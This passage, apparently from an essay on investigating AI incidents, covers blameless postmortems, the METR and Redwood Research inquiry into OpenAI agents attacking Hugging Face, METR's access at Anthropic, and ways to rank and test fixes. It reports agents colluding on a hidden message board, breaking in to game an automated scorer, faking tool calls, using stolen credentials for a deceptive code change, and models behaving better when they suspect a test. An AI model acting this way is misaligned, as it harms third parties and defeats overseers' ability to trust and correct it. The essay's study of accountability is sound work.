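Many software companies write blameless postmortems to get franker accounts from their staff. The writers assume that everyone involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and don't name a culprit. John Allspaw, who described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, argued that engineers who expect a reprimand will leave out the details needed to understand a failure. Disciplining the engineer after the near-deletion would teach colleagues to keep quiet, without changing the agent's credentials.

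The main objection to postmortems that avoid blaming individuals is that they easily leave out the decisions those people made. "The agent had excessive permissions" omits that somebody granted them, perhaps against advice. Medicine has had the same argument. In 2009, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American physicians known for their work on patient safety, wrote that a no-blame approach suits honest slips but not doctors who keep ignoring an established rule, such as washing their hands. They proposed penalties for repeat offenders.

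Their distinction seems right, and investigators can apply it by asking whether a competent colleague with the same information and workload would probably have done the same thing. The test applies to managers as well as on-call staff. A postmortem can leave out names and still record which role made each decision, when, and on what information.

Blamelessness is also a promise from an employer to its employees, so a company can't claim it for itself when its agents have harmed someone else. AI companies can also be tempted to blame the model. "The model behaved unexpectedly" may be true, but it leaves out who chose to run that model without its usual safeguards.

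### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation of an AI incident to date concerns OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice to clarify questions and fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

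They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It formally covered June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had just proposed that investigators of such incidents establish this, as The Decoder reported. In HFACS terms, the outside investigators could study the unsafe acts and some of their preconditions, but not supervision or the organisation.

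They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. They therefore could not replay the incident on that model, the method that had helped Anthropic reject its first explanation.

The quality of the evidence depended on how OpenAI selected it. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search favours agents that attacked over agents that saw the message board and did nothing. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for the message board's location. Some were duplicates of the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts came from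 agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, although the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity because some fragments were missing.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked, all of them small and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent successfully rewrote its transcript, but could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator access to the machines running the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents.

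No team could have read the material in six days. One person would need about 36 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and many of the transcripts were several times longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

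The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. A second reading by another developer's model might have caught some of these errors, though that model would have had its own biases.

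OpenAI could also redact any information that was not public. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they mention, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on companies to invite them back have a reason to soften their criticism.

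OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Neither team confirmed the other's account, because the outside team did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Why agents went to Hugging Face | They inferred that it might host models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
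| The agents' prompt | Left out | One of the seven questions |
| Safeguards and planned fixes | Included | Excluded |

The two explanations of motive point to different fixes. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI should keep solutions out of reach. If they wanted to fool the scorer, removing impossible tasks and explaining the scoring would help more. The outsiders' version has some support beyond what the agents wrote, because the agents already knew how to generate the answer to any task when they attacked Hugging Face. They had worked this out days earlier, within hours of setting up the message board. Still, the motives were mixed. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) mentions agents that joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain credentials.

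Both accounts treat impossible tasks as a contributing factor. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that, according to OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. Some of that difference may arise because agents that can't finish a task presumably run longer and have more time to find the board.

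### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms when it announced in September 2026 that METR would investigate all four Claude incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with METR.

In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants outsiders to judge the evidence for the public. Six METR employees moved into its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

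METR's list of updates runs to November 5, about when the initial eight weeks would have ended, and includes no result on the Claude incidents. The list is incomplete, however, because it also omits the Hugging Face investigation.

METR has used the new access to report on another subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, although it still had the right to veto the whole text. The reviewers explain that they had worked only from the company's own internal report. Outsiders with deeper access see more secrets that a company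 may want to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of independence. It matters more that METR could disclose the redactions and describe which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is the hardest to answer, because careful and honest investigators can publish criticism, as METR has done, but can't compel a company to let them in after its next accident.

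### Auditors, regulators and a public board

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the first auditors may start before they have anything official to audit against. Auditors also do a different job from investigators. They check whether a company follows its rules, but an accident can happen because the rules were inadequate.

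A regulator can compel answers. After the break-ins, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to Bloomberg. The Commission can fine providers, which gives companies a reason to cooperate but also a reason to have lawyers write their answers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts testing done for research.

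Critics of investigations by invitation want a public board modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can subpoena evidence but can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its final reports out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to help establish the facts, but the board alone determines the probable cause. It can therefore use a company's knowledge without letting the company control the conclusion, which addresses the main weakness of both inside and outside investigators.

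For AI, such a board would have to protect trade secrets, choose which of many thousands of incidents to investigate, and recruit people who understand the most advanced models. It would also need legal protection from political interference. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which exposed Microsoft's uncorrected explanation, had no subpoena power, and the US government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another major hack.

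### Weak and strong fixes

An investigator can find the right causes and still recommend a fix that changes little. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, ranks corrective actions by how likely they are to work and last. The weakest actions depend on people remembering to behave differently, while the strongest change the equipment or process to make the mistake difficult or impossible. The last column applies the same idea to AI agents.

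| Strength | Hospital examples | Comparable actions for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | An instruction to stay within scope; a policy on lending credentials |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software changes, lighter workloads | A classifier that blocks suspicious actions; a checklist before each test |
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler processes, connectors that fit only the right tube | No route to the internet; credentials that can't delete anything |

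Hospitals mostly choose the weaker fixes at the top of the table. In 2018, Peter Hibbert and colleagues reported on 1,137 recommendations from 227 root-cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% of the recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. In 2017, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reported on eight years of analyses at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common solution, and several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analyses.

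These studies measured what hospitals proposed, not whether it worked, and the ranking is based more on engineering judgement than on trials. Two events of the same type can also have different causes. Weak actions are probably popular because the investigating team can usually arrange them without a budget, and someone can mark "staff retrained" as complete within a week.

The measures Anthropic announced in August 2026 span the table's categories. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal their test environments from the internet by default and to confirm that every challenge is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task often look for other routes. A new classifier can block an attempted escape and end the run. Testers must also tell the model what is in scope, worded as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about its surroundings. This is probably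 the weakest measure, because in Anthropic's replays a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns.

Training a model doesn't fit the ranking well. Retraining hospital staff is a weak fix partly because people forget the training and leave their jobs. A trained model keeps its weights, and every copy has the same ones, but the training may not carry over to situations that developers didn't anticipate.

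Even strong fixes protect only the systems they cover. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the break-ins occurred. Similarly, OpenAI repaired Artifactory in July, but agents soon found another way out.

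### Has the fix worked?

When a failure is rare, the fact that it hasn't happened again is weak evidence that a fix worked, though companies often cite it. If a serious incident happens once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that the next year will pass without one even if nobody fixes anything.

The rule of three turns the earlier calculation of clean reruns into a quick estimate. If n independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is approximately

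p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. The same rule shows how many clean trials a company needs before it can be confident that an old failure rate has fallen. The Claude break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved about one run in 23,500, so confidence that the rate had fallen would require around 70,000 clean runs under the same conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in nine of 43 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For a rate that high, about 14 clean runs would be enough.

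More common failures bring a different problem, regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a company's agents cause an average of four incidents a month, and managers order retraining after any month with eight or more. Chance alone would produce such a month about one time in 20. Even if the retraining did nothing, the next month would still average four incidents, a drop of at least half. To avoid wrongly crediting the retraining with this drop, the company could compare the new figure with its long-run average, or introduce the fix in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest.

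Testing a fix is usually faster than waiting for another accident, and strong fixes have the further advantage of being quicker to test. The firm in the near-deletion can check in a minute whether the agent's new credentials allow it to delete a table. If it relied on an instruction not to delete customer tables, it would need about 300 runs without a failure just to show a failure rate below 1%. Outsiders can also test a safeguard by deliberately attacking it. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

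To test whether its newer models had improved, Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, with a misconfigured task whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one did so in 31% of runs and the other in 33%.

A drop of about 50 percentage points is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few runs, and it suggests that the models differ. But the remaining rate of 31% is high. At that rate, at least one of ten runs would include a severely harmful action 98% of the time. The test was also built around one of Mythos 5's failures, which may make the newer models look better than they are, as with the biased-reasoning scenarios.

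How the results carry over to real systems is also unclear. Anthropic notes that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test may overstate the danger if they would have held back on the real internet, or understate it if they behave better when they suspect a test.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both studied the institute's own incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains most of the improvement, the newer models could be nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever they fail to recognise a test. Sealing the test network reduces the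 risk whichever explanation is right, and engineers can check the seal before every run.
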